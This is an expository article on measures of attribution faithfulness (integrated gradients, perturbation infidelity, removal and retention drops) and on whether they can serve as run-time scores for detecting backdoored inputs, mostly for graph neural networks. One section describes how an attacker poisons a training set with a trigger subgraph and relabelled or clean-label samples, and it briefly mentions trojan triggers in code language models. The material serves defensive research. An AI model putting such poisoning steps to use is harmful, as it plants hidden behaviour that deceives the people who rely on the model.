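# Fidelity and infidelity of feature attributions, and their use as a score for detecting backdoored inputs

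## What feature attributions claim, and what a backdoor is

A feature attribution gives each feature of a machine-learning model's input a score for its importance to one output. A feature might be a pixel of an image, a word of a sentence or an edge of a graph. Engineers and auditors read attributions to find out what a model relied on. The scores can be wrong, so researchers devised measures that test them by changing the input and observing the output. Many of these measures are called fidelity or infidelity. *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (Jiang and Li, 2022) uses two of them to detect backdoored inputs. It subtracts one from the other and treats a high result as a sign that an attacker planted a hidden pattern in the input.

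### From a probability to a mask

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each class, such as 0.93 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog". An attribution explains one of those probabilities, usually that of the predicted class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution of an output $F(x)$ as a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ relative to a baseline input $x'$.

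The baseline is needed because crediting a feature means comparing the output with what it would have been without that feature, and most models cannot run on an input with a feature missing. An image classifier, for example, needs a number for every pixel. Someone therefore has to choose values to stand in for the removed features. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other options, including the average of the data, an example from the training set, and a blurred copy of the image. Different choices can give different scores for the same model and input, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

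The method that produces the scores is called an explainer. A crude one takes the gradient, the rate at which the output moves when a single feature moves a little. Sundararajan and colleagues show it failing on $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

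$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, and 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough to compute them. Completeness does not determine how the credit is divided among the inputs. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, while a method from game theory assigns one half to each variable. Integrated gradients also gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline the fur of a black cat gets no credit, however much the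 model relies on it.

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) explains the predictions of graph neural networks, which classify graphs or their nodes by passing numerical messages along the edges. It multiplies each edge by an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and tunes the weights by gradient descent so that the weighted graph still yields the predicted class with high probability. A penalty on the sum of the weights lowers the weights of edges the prediction does not need. A second penalty, on entropy, pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the low-weight edges, leaving a small subgraph. The objective rewards a subgraph that is enough on its own for the prediction, but has no term for how the prediction changes when that subgraph is removed.

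Both explainers produce graded scores, but many tests need a yes or no for each feature. The features kept as important form the mask. One can keep the $k$ features with the highest scores, or every feature above a threshold, as Jiang and Li do when they turn edge scores into ones and zeros. If five edges score 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.2 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 keeps three of them and a top-two rule keeps two. The result of a test that uses only the mask therefore depends on the rule for choosing features as well as on the scores.

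### Faithful or merely convincing

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) insists on keeping the two separate, and gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust reasons that the model never used.

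*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear case of this. It replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the top, until no learned weights remained. Guided backpropagation, an explainer that passes gradients back through the network and discards the negative ones, produced the same heat-maps throughout. The maps look sensible and trace the outline of the bird in the picture, but they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The bird stayed visible in its maps after randomisation, but the signed ranking of the pixels lost all correlation with the original almost at once, a change that someone judging by eye would have missed.

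Overlap with an object that a human has outlined is no safer a guide to faithfulness. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares a brain-tumour classifier trained with and without an extra objective that makes heat-maps consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. With the objective, the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%, but the results on faithfulness were mixed. The new model scored better when pixels were restored in order of importance (0.78 against 0.73, higher is better), the old one scored better when they were deleted in that order (0.36 against 0.41, lower is better), and both scored 0.57 on a region-by-region version. These results come from one dataset and one random seed, but they show that a heat-map can move onto the tumour without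 a consistent gain in faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from such cases that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. They treat a heat-map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered most. One can test that claim by erasing those parts and checking whether the decision changes.

Erasing parts of an input can only test the effect of what is in it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) trained a model on pictures of sheep and cows, with a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures. The model learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep without one as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method for image networks, highlighted the sheep. The cause was the missing square, which no score on that picture's pixels could have identified. An attacker's pattern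 is easier to find in this respect, because it has to be in the input to have its effect.

### One poisoned training set

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that an attacker gets a model to learn. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a simple version of the attack. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 graphs, half of class 0 and half of class 1, and the attacker wants to be able to make the model answer "class 1", the target label. The attacker designs a small trigger, say four nodes all connected to one another. In each of 50 class 0 graphs, the attacker picks four nodes at random, replaces the connections among them with those of the trigger, and changes the label from 0 to 1. These 50 graphs still look like class 0 in most other respects, but they share the trigger, which predicts their new label, so the model learns to associate the trigger with class 1.

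On clean inputs, which contain no trigger, the trained model performs about as well as a model without a backdoor, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the attack. On a backdoored input, which contains the trigger, it returns the target label. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) defines the attack success rate as the percentage of triggered test samples that the model misclassifies as the target label. If the target label is class 1, and the model assigns it to 184 of 200 class 0 test graphs containing the trigger, the rate is 92%.

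In the clean-label variant, the attacker plants the trigger only in graphs that already belong to class 1 and changes no labels, so someone who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. The red square on the sheep has the same structure, except that the experimenters put it there. Attackers can also combine the two variants. *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis* (2023) describes putting triggers in both relabelled graphs of class 0 and correctly labelled graphs of class 1.

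### What a defender may be looking for

"Backdoor detection" covers three jobs, which *DeBackdoor* (2025) separates in its survey of defences.

- **Finding a backdoored model.** The defender inspects the network itself, for instance by searching for a small pattern that would push inputs into one class, and needs no triggered example.
- **Finding poisoned training samples.** The defender has the training set and wants to clean it. One method groups the samples by the activations they cause inside the network and discards the suspicious group.
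- **Flagging a triggered input at run time.** The model is already in use, inputs arrive one by one, and the defender must decide on each without knowing its true label. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) cites two examples: STRIP, which looks for predictions of unusually low entropy, and Februus, which uses Grad-CAM to locate a suspected trigger and cut it out.

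Jiang and Li built their score to flag inputs at run time, whereas Downer and colleagues search for poisoned graphs in the training set. Both assume that the defender has a clean validation set, a small set of inputs known to contain no triggers. A good result on one task is weak evidence about the other, because someone cleaning a training set has the labels and time to compare all the samples.

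Both uses of attributions rest on the idea that if one small pattern decides the output, removing it should change the output greatly, and keeping only that pattern should change the output little. A triggered graph might get 0.97 for class 1, 0.10 with the trigger removed, and 0.95 with only the trigger kept. Jiang and Li also argue that clean graphs should behave differently. A clean graph has a part that supports its class too, but a trigger has to outweigh that part, or the model would still give the right answer. So the trigger's influence must be larger.

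That argument has gaps. It does not cover a triggered graph whose true class is already the target label, where the trigger does not have to override evidence for another class. It also assumes that the explainer finds the trigger. If the mask selects other edges, removing them does not test the trigger's effect. And the predictions for some clean inputs also depend on one small part. Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer picks out the NO₂ group, a cluster of three atoms, in molecules. If a classifier relies on that group alone, removing it from a clean molecule will affect the prediction much as removing the trigger from a triggered graph does. Experiments are needed to determine how often these cases occur.

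### Hits and false alarms

A detector gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose that 1,000 inputs arrive, 50 of them backdoored, with this result:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean | 38 | 912 | 950 |

The true positive rate is the share of backdoored inputs that the detector flags, 40 out of 50, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, 38 out of 950, or 0.04. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 40 out of 78, or 0.51, so nearly half the alarms are false. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, here 0.63, and it is high only when both are. (Jiang and Li report a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate. In the usual security sense these are the share of backdoored inputs let through, here 0.20, and the false positive rate.)

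Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 95.2% in this example, but a detector that never flags anything would score 95.0%. Downer and colleagues make this complaint about earlier work on backdoored graphs, including Jiang and Li's, where accuracy can look excellent even when the F1 score is poor because most samples are clean. F1 also depends on the mix of inputs. With the same two rates and equal numbers of clean and backdoored inputs, precision would rise to 0.95 and F1 to 0.87, even though the detector would be no better.

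AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold or on the proportion of backdoored inputs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A defender still has to pick a threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare.

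### Two quantities called infidelity

Researchers use the word "infidelity" for two different quantities. Yeh and colleagues (2019) use it for the expected squared error in predicting, from an attribution, how the output changes when the input is perturbed. Jiang and Li use it for the drop in the predicted class's probability when only the important features are kept, which language model researchers call sufficiency. Lower values are better for both, so a mix-up is easy to miss. Multiplying every score in an attribution by ten preserves the ranking, so a top-$k$ mask keeps the same features and the second quantity stays the same, but the squared error can change enormously. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two quantities can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

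*Perturbation infidelity* is an unambiguous name for the squared error, and *retention drop* is one for the fall in probability. The counterpart of the retention drop is the *removal drop*, the fall in probability when the important features are removed. Other authors call it fidelity or comprehensiveness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's survey, "fidelity" instead means how closely a simple model built as an explanation reproduces the original model's decisions.

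## Infidelity as error in predicting the effect of perturbations

Perturbation infidelity treats an attribution as a set of predictions. If one pixel has a score of 0.3 and another a score of 0.2, removing both should lower the output by 0.5, and anyone who can run the model can check. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the measure as the expected squared error of such predictions:

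$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu_I}\left[\big(I\cdot\phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output on the input $x$, and $\phi$ is the attribution. The perturbation $I$ lists the amount to subtract from each feature, so $x - I$ is the altered input and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the fall in the output. The product $I\cdot\phi$ is the fall that the attribution predicts, calculated by multiplying each feature's change by its score and adding the results. Perturbations are drawn from a probability distribution $\mu_I$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. The best possible value is zero, which means that the attribution correctly predicts the change in output for perturbations drawn from $\mu_I$, but not necessarily for others.

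In this formula, a feature's score is a rate, the change in output per unit of the feature. Many explainers instead return the feature's whole contribution, which can rank features differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts future capital as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, for investments of \$100,000 and \$1,000. The second investment has the higher rate (10 against 1.05), but the first contributes more (\$105,000 against \$10,000). Ancona and colleagues call rates local attributions and contributions global ones. To test a global attribution, one replaces $I$ in the product with a list of ones and zeros that marks the removed features.

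### From completeness to a squared error

Completeness concerns the sum of the scores under a single perturbation, the removal of all features at once. Ancona and colleagues extend it to subsets with *sensitivity-n*, which an attribution method satisfies if, for every subset of $n$ features, the scores in the subset add up to the fall in output when those features are set to zero. This is completeness when $n$ is the total number of features, and when $n = 1$ it describes *occlusion*, which sets one feature at a time to zero and uses the fall in output as that feature's score.

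Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods they study, including occlusion and integrated gradients, satisfies sensitivity-n for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly. One number per feature can't represent an effect that depends on which other features are present. They therefore measure how close each method comes. They draw 100 random subsets of $n$ features from each input, compute the correlation between the summed scores and the actual falls in the model's output, and average the correlations over a thousand inputs.

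Occlusion did best for very small subsets and got steadily worse as the subset size $n$ grew, while integrated gradients better captured the joint effect of many features. The same pattern appeared when Ancona and colleagues deleted the pixels of a handwritten zero in order of importance. Occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. All the methods agreed on a very shallow, nearly linear network for classifying film reviews.

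Yeh and colleagues make two changes to this test. They allow any random perturbation, whereas Ancona and colleagues set features to a fixed value, and they replace the correlation with a squared error. The correlation gives a separate result for each $n$, and doubling every score doesn't change it. The squared error gives one number for the whole distribution of perturbations, is easier to minimise, and penalises scores of the wrong size as well as scores in the wrong proportions. *Captum* (2020), which describes an open-source library of explainers, presents infidelity as a generalisation of sensitivity-n.

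### Two features, either of which is enough

For example, a model might have two binary features and output 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. The input is $(1,1)$. The evaluator removes the first feature, the second, or both, each with probability 1/3. The table compares the actual falls in output with those implied by three attributions.

| Removed | Actual fall | Implied by 0 each | Implied by 1/2 each | Implied by 1/3 each |
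|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second feature | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **INFD** | | **1/3** | **1/6** | **1/9** |

The scores of 1/2 are the *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. They average a feature's effect over every possible order of adding the features. Whichever feature comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half. These scores satisfy completeness, but they wrongly imply that removing a single feature changes the output. Scores of 1/3 spread the error more evenly and have the lowest INFD of any attribution, but they violate completeness because they add up to only 2/3.

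No attribution has an INFD of zero, because predicting the single removals correctly requires both scores to be 0, while predicting the joint removal correctly requires them to sum to 1. The remaining 1/9 comes from the form of the explanation, so a better explainer could not reduce it. An attribution of $(1, 0)$, which gives one feature all the credit, has an INFD of 1/3, no better than an attribution that gives neither feature any credit.

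### The most faithful attribution depends on the perturbations

Yeh and colleagues derive a formula for the attribution with the lowest INFD:

$$\phi^* = \left(\int I I^\top d\mu_I\right)^{-1}\left(\int I I^\top\, \mathrm{IG}(f,x,I)\, d\mu_I\right)$$

The term $\mathrm{IG}(f,x,I)$ is integrated gradients with $x - I$ as the baseline, before the multiplication by the change in each feature. Its dot product with $I$ equals the fall $f(x) - f(x-I)$. The second bracket is therefore the average of each perturbation times the fall it causes, and the formula is an ordinary least-squares regression of falls on perturbations. In the two-feature example, it reduces to $2a + b = 1$ and $a + 2b = 1$, so both scores are 1/3.

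The formula works only if the perturbations are varied enough for the first bracket to have an inverse. If the only perturbation replaces the whole input with a baseline, infinitely many attributions have zero INFD, namely all those that satisfy completeness. In such cases, Yeh and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix or use a pseudo-inverse.

Since $\mu_I$ appears in both brackets, changing the perturbations changes the answer. Yeh and colleagues show that several well-known explainers are each optimal for some choice:

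| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest INFD |
|---|---|
| Replace the whole input with a fixed baseline | Any that satisfies completeness, such as integrated gradients |
| Change one feature by a vanishingly small amount | The gradient |
| Set one feature to zero | Occlusion |
| Remove random subsets, with weights taken from game theory | Shapley values |

(For occlusion and Shapley values, the match holds after multiplying the optimal rates by the input.)

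In the two-feature example, the best score for each feature depends on how often both are removed together. Let $p$ be the probability of removing both features, and split the remaining probability equally between the two single removals. The best score for each feature is then $2p/(1+3p)$. At $p = 0$ this score is 0, the same as under occlusion, because either feature can replace the other. The INFD is also zero, the best possible value, even though the attribution gives no credit to the only two features the model uses. The score rises to 1/3 at $p = 1/3$ and approaches the Shapley value of 1/2 as $p$ approaches 1.

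The gradient can also score best in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$ to show the gradient failing. A tiny change to $x$ leaves the output at 1, which the gradient of zero predicts exactly, so its INFD is zero. If the perturbation takes $x$ down to 0, the output falls by 1 and the gradient's squared error is 1, whereas a rate of 1/2 would have predicted the fall correctly.

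Yeh and colleagues see these results as a way to unify existing explainers and to design new ones by choosing a perturbation and then solving for its best attribution. They propose two perturbations. *Noisy baseline* replaces the input with a baseline plus random noise, which makes the completeness test less dependent on the exact baseline. *Square removal* deletes random square patches from an image. They argue that deleting scattered pixels removes little information, because the neighbouring pixels still show what was there.

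The results also mean that INFD can't show whether gradients or Shapley values are more faithful in general. It only measures how well each predicts the effects of a given set of changes, so someone has to argue that those changes are the relevant ones. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that, for any measure of faithfulness, the general idea of accurately representing a model doesn't determine which comparisons to make, so the choice has to depend on what the explanation is for. The changes used vary between papers. For example, *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) computes INFD by multiplying every feature by its own random number between 0 and 1, which dims the whole input and almost never removes a feature completely. Its INFD therefore measures something different from an INFD computed by removing squares.

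### Stability, and when smoothing helps

Yeh and colleagues pair INFD with a second measure, *max-sensitivity*, which asks how much the attribution itself changes when the input changes slightly:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\|$$

Here $\Phi$ is the explainer, $y$ is any input within a small distance $r$ of $x$, and the result is the largest change in the attribution over that neighbourhood. A high value is a reason for distrust, since two images that look identical to a person can then have very different explanations. Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum by scaling each attribution to length 1, trying 50 random points with no pixel changed by more than 0.1, and keeping the largest difference. This search can miss the true maximum, so the reported value is a lower bound. It also requires running the explainer again at every point.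 Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that this can take very long for slow explainers.

An explainer that returns the same scores for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value, but explains nothing. Low sensitivity alone is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Some sensitivity is also legitimate, because a model may respond differently at two neighbouring inputs. For explainers that work by removing features, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) bounds the change in an attribution by the product of the distance between the two inputs, a factor for how the explainer removes features, and a factor for how it summarises their effects. The removal factor grows with the model's sensitivity.

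Yeh and colleagues prove that if an attribution varies much more than the model does, INFD must be large at some nearby input. They give an example with two variables, $a$ and $b$. The function is continuous, but its gradient alternates between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in narrow bands. At $(20, 11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1,0)$, which implies that $b$ is irrelevant. At $(20, 12.1)$ the gradient is $(0,1)$. Raising $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18, but the gradient at the starting point predicts no change, so the squared error is 4. The average gradient over a wide area is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts a rise of 2.

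Averaging attributions over many slightly altered copies of the input is the idea behind an existing technique called SmoothGrad. Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed attribution $\Phi_k$ is never higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original across the neighbourhood. INFD needs further conditions:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

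The integral is the average INFD of the original attributions at neighbouring inputs $z$, with weights $k$. The constant $C_1$ is small when the model's response to a perturbation differs little between $x$ and its neighbours, relative to the errors of the neighbours' attributions at $x$. The constant $C_2$ is at most 1, and is small when those errors have different signs and cancel in the average. For example, with $C_1 = 0.04$ and $C_2 = 0.5$, the fraction is 0.83, so smoothing brings the INFD at least 17% below the neighbourhood average.

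Smoothing thus lowers both measures when the explanation changes a lot between nearby inputs, the model changes comparatively little, and the errors point in different directions. The guarantee requires $C_2 < 1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for any $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, but the denominator is positive only when $C_1$ is below 1/4. Above 1/4 the bound would be negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

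Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient cut its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its INFD from 4.12 to 1.84. As they widened the smoothing neighbourhood from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but INFD fell at first and then rose, so too much smoothing does harm. They say smoothing improved both measures for every explainer on every dataset. This slightly overstates their results, because the gradient's max-sensitivity on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 was 1.15 with and without smoothing, and the INFD of guided backpropagation on the larger photographs of ImageNet stayed at 0.15.

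### Scores on images, and a study with 16 people

The main comparison uses square removal and averages over 50 images per dataset. In the table below, SHAP estimates Shapley values, and Square is the attribution that Yeh and colleagues compute to minimise INFD under square removal.

| Attribution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
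| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Square has the lowest infidelity throughout the table. Yeh and colleagues call this "as expected", because they fit Square to 20,000 random square removals and then score it on 1,000 more from the same distribution, while the other methods don't use that kind of perturbation. They also find that SHAP has the lowest INFD when the perturbations follow SHAP's own weights. The table shows that the optimisation works, but it is not independent evidence that Square describes the networks better. On ImageNet, Square also had the highest max-sensitivity of all the methods, 1.33 against 1.16 for the plain gradient. SHAP has no ImageNet score because it produced only noise on images of that size.

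On ImageNet, guided backpropagation has a lower INFD than the gradient or integrated gradients, even though its heat-maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. So an explainer can have a better INFD than another explainer even if its output is only weakly connected to what the model has learned.

Yeh and colleagues ran a similar randomisation test, replacing only the last layer of an ImageNet classifier. When they kept the signs of the scores, the rankings before and after were only weakly correlated for every method tested, at between 0.10 and 0.18. When they ignored the signs, the correlation was 0.28 for Square and between 0.57 and 0.62 for the gradient, integrated gradients and their smoothed versions. With signs ignored, then, Square depended more on the trained weights than the other methods. This is better evidence for Square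 than its INFD, because Yeh and colleagues did not optimise Square for the randomisation test.

They also tested whether low INFD helps people. They made pictures with an image of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two models. In the first model's training data, the image and caption always agreed. This model came to rely on the image, and was 90% accurate with the image alone but 50% with the caption alone. For the second model, they swapped the image at random 60% of the time, so it learned to rely on the caption. Sixteen people then looked at pictures, predictions and heat-maps, and were asked which half the model was using.

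| Attribution | INFD | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Optimal for this test | 0.00 | 0.88 |

This design avoids the usual objection that human judges reward plausible explanations, because the experimenters knew which answers were correct. Yeh and colleagues conclude that INFD broadly agrees with how well people do. But guessing would give 0.50, and each person saw each attribution twice, so each share of correct answers is based on 32 answers. The first three shares correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, which are too close to support any ranking, and only the optimal attribution, with 28, is clearly different.

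That attribution had a large advantage. Its perturbations remove either the left or the right half of the picture, so its scores measure how the output changes when each half is removed, which is almost exactly what participants were asked. Its INFD was also guaranteed to be zero, because the only two perturbations share no pixels, and the scores in each half can therefore match the fall in output from removing that half without affecting the other. The study shows that an attribution built for a particular question can help people answer it when general-purpose ones leave them guessing, but not that INFD would pick the most helpful attribution when nobody knows the right perturbation in advance.

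### Squared units

INFD is measured in the square of the model's output units. If the output in the two-feature example were 10 instead of 1, the best attribution would have scores of 10/3, and its INFD would rise from 1/9 to 100/9, about 11, although the explanation would be no worse. The same problem arises when one evaluator uses probabilities and another, like Gevaert and colleagues, uses *logits*, the unbounded scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.

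Yeh and colleagues remove part of the problem by what they call optimal scaling. Before scoring an attribution, they multiply it by the constant that makes its INFD as low as possible. Gevaert and colleagues write the constant out:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(I\cdot\phi)\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(I\cdot\phi)^2\right]}$$

For the Shapley values in the two-feature example, $\beta$ is 2/3, which turns scores of 1/2 into scores of 1/3 and lowers the INFD from 1/6 to 1/9, the same as for the best attribution. After scaling, multiplying every score by ten no longer changes the INFD, so different explainers can be compared on the same input. But the scaled INFD depends only on the proportions between scores, so it doesn't penalise an attribution that gets every effect wrong by the same factor.

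INFD still depends on the units of the output after scaling. Scaling does limit INFD to the average squared fall in the output, because $\beta$ can be zero and that is the INFD of an attribution of zeros. A probability can't fall by more than 1, so a scaled INFD computed on probabilities can't exceed 1. The CIFAR-10 values of around 16 must therefore come from an unbounded output such as a logit. The values of 2.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on ImageNet also don't show that Square explains the ImageNet model more than fifty times better, since the two networks' outputs may fall by different amounts. Dividing each INFD by the average squared fall would remove the units. In the two-feature example, this ratio is one third for the best attribution, meaning that one third of the squared change is unexplained, whatever the scale of the output.

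Infidelity also varies between inputs to a single model. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) found an average INFD of 5.99 in its first experiment, with a standard deviation of 23.64 and individual values from 0 to 481.10. With such a wide spread, a few inputs can determine the average. The study concludes that the results depend on which samples the evaluator uses.

Gevaert and colleagues, who compared 14 explainers on eight image datasets, say that the absolute values of most such measures carry "little to no semantic meaning". They compare each explainer with random scores on the same image and test whether the differences are consistent over 256 images. INFD is more useful for ranking attributions of the same output under the same perturbations than as an absolute value. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) uses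 it this way and reports that explainers satisfying all three of its theoretical principles usually have lower INFD than those that don't.

### Why INFD makes an awkward backdoor score

Raw INFD is least reliable when different inputs are compared against one threshold, which a run-time backdoor detector has to do. No published detector appears to use it as a score, though a little-known one may exist. The closest work measures other things. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023) uses occlusion to look for triggers in program code, such as a line whose only effect is to make a bug-finding model answer "safe". *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) computes five measures for each image, none of which is INFD. One measure is how often part of a suspect image overrides the model's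 prediction when pasted into clean images.

Normalising INFD would fix the units, but it would still measure the quality of the explanation and reveal little about the input. If one feature completely determines the output, as a trigger might, an attribution that gives it all the credit has an INFD of zero. If two features each contribute half of the output independently, an attribution that gives each a score of 1/2 also has an INFD of zero, so INFD doesn't distinguish a concentrated cause from a spread-out one.

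A trigger that works only when complete is no easier to recognise. Let the output be 1 only if both of two features are present, and use the same three removals as before. Every removal now lowers the output by 1, the best scores are 2/3 each, and the INFD is 1/9. The INFD was also 1/9 in the example where either feature was enough, even though removing one feature there left the output unchanged. An explainer might still make systematically larger or smaller errors on triggered inputs than on clean ones, which a detector could exploit, but only an experiment could establish that.

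## Fidelity by removing the important features and by keeping only them

INFD checks every score in an attribution against many perturbations. The removal drop and the retention drop use only the mask, and each needs a single altered input. For an input $x$ with predicted class $c$ and a mask $R$, they are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = f_c(x) - f_c(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^- = f_c(x) - f_c(x^{R})$$

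Here $f_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the features in the mask, and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features. The class stays fixed, even if the model would assign the altered input to another class. A good mask has a high removal drop and a low retention drop. In the earlier example of a triggered graph, a mask that contains exactly the trigger has a removal drop of 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87 and a retention drop of 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02. Both measures can be negative. A negative retention drop means removing everything outside the mask raised the probability of class $c$.

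### Graphs, text and a tangle of names

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, trace the removal drop for graphs to work by Pope and colleagues in 2019, and the retention drop to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020). The survey gives each measure in two forms. The probability form averages the drops above over a set of graphs. The accuracy form counts only whether the predicted class is right:

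$$\mathrm{Fid}^+_{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat y_i^{\setminus R} = y_i)\Big) \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^-_{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat y_i^{R} = y_i)\Big)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction for graph $i$, before or after the change. If $y_i$ is the true label, $\mathrm{Fid}^+_{acc}$ is the accuracy lost by removing the important features. Yuan and colleagues instead describe $y_i$ as the model's original prediction. The first term is then always 1, and the result is the share of graphs whose predicted class changes. A run-time detector has to use the predicted class.

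The probability form is more sensitive. If removing the mask lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.97 to 0.60, the removal drop is 0.37 in probability but 0 in accuracy, because the prediction doesn't change. Zheng and colleagues write the accuracy form with an absolute value around each difference, so a graph that the model classifies wrongly at first and correctly after the removal counts as +1 in their version and −1 in the survey's.

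For text, DeYoung and colleagues introduced the same two differences in 2020 as part of ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models. They delete the words in the mask to measure *comprehensiveness* and keep only those words to measure *sufficiency*. Despite its name, a low sufficiency score means that the words are sufficient.

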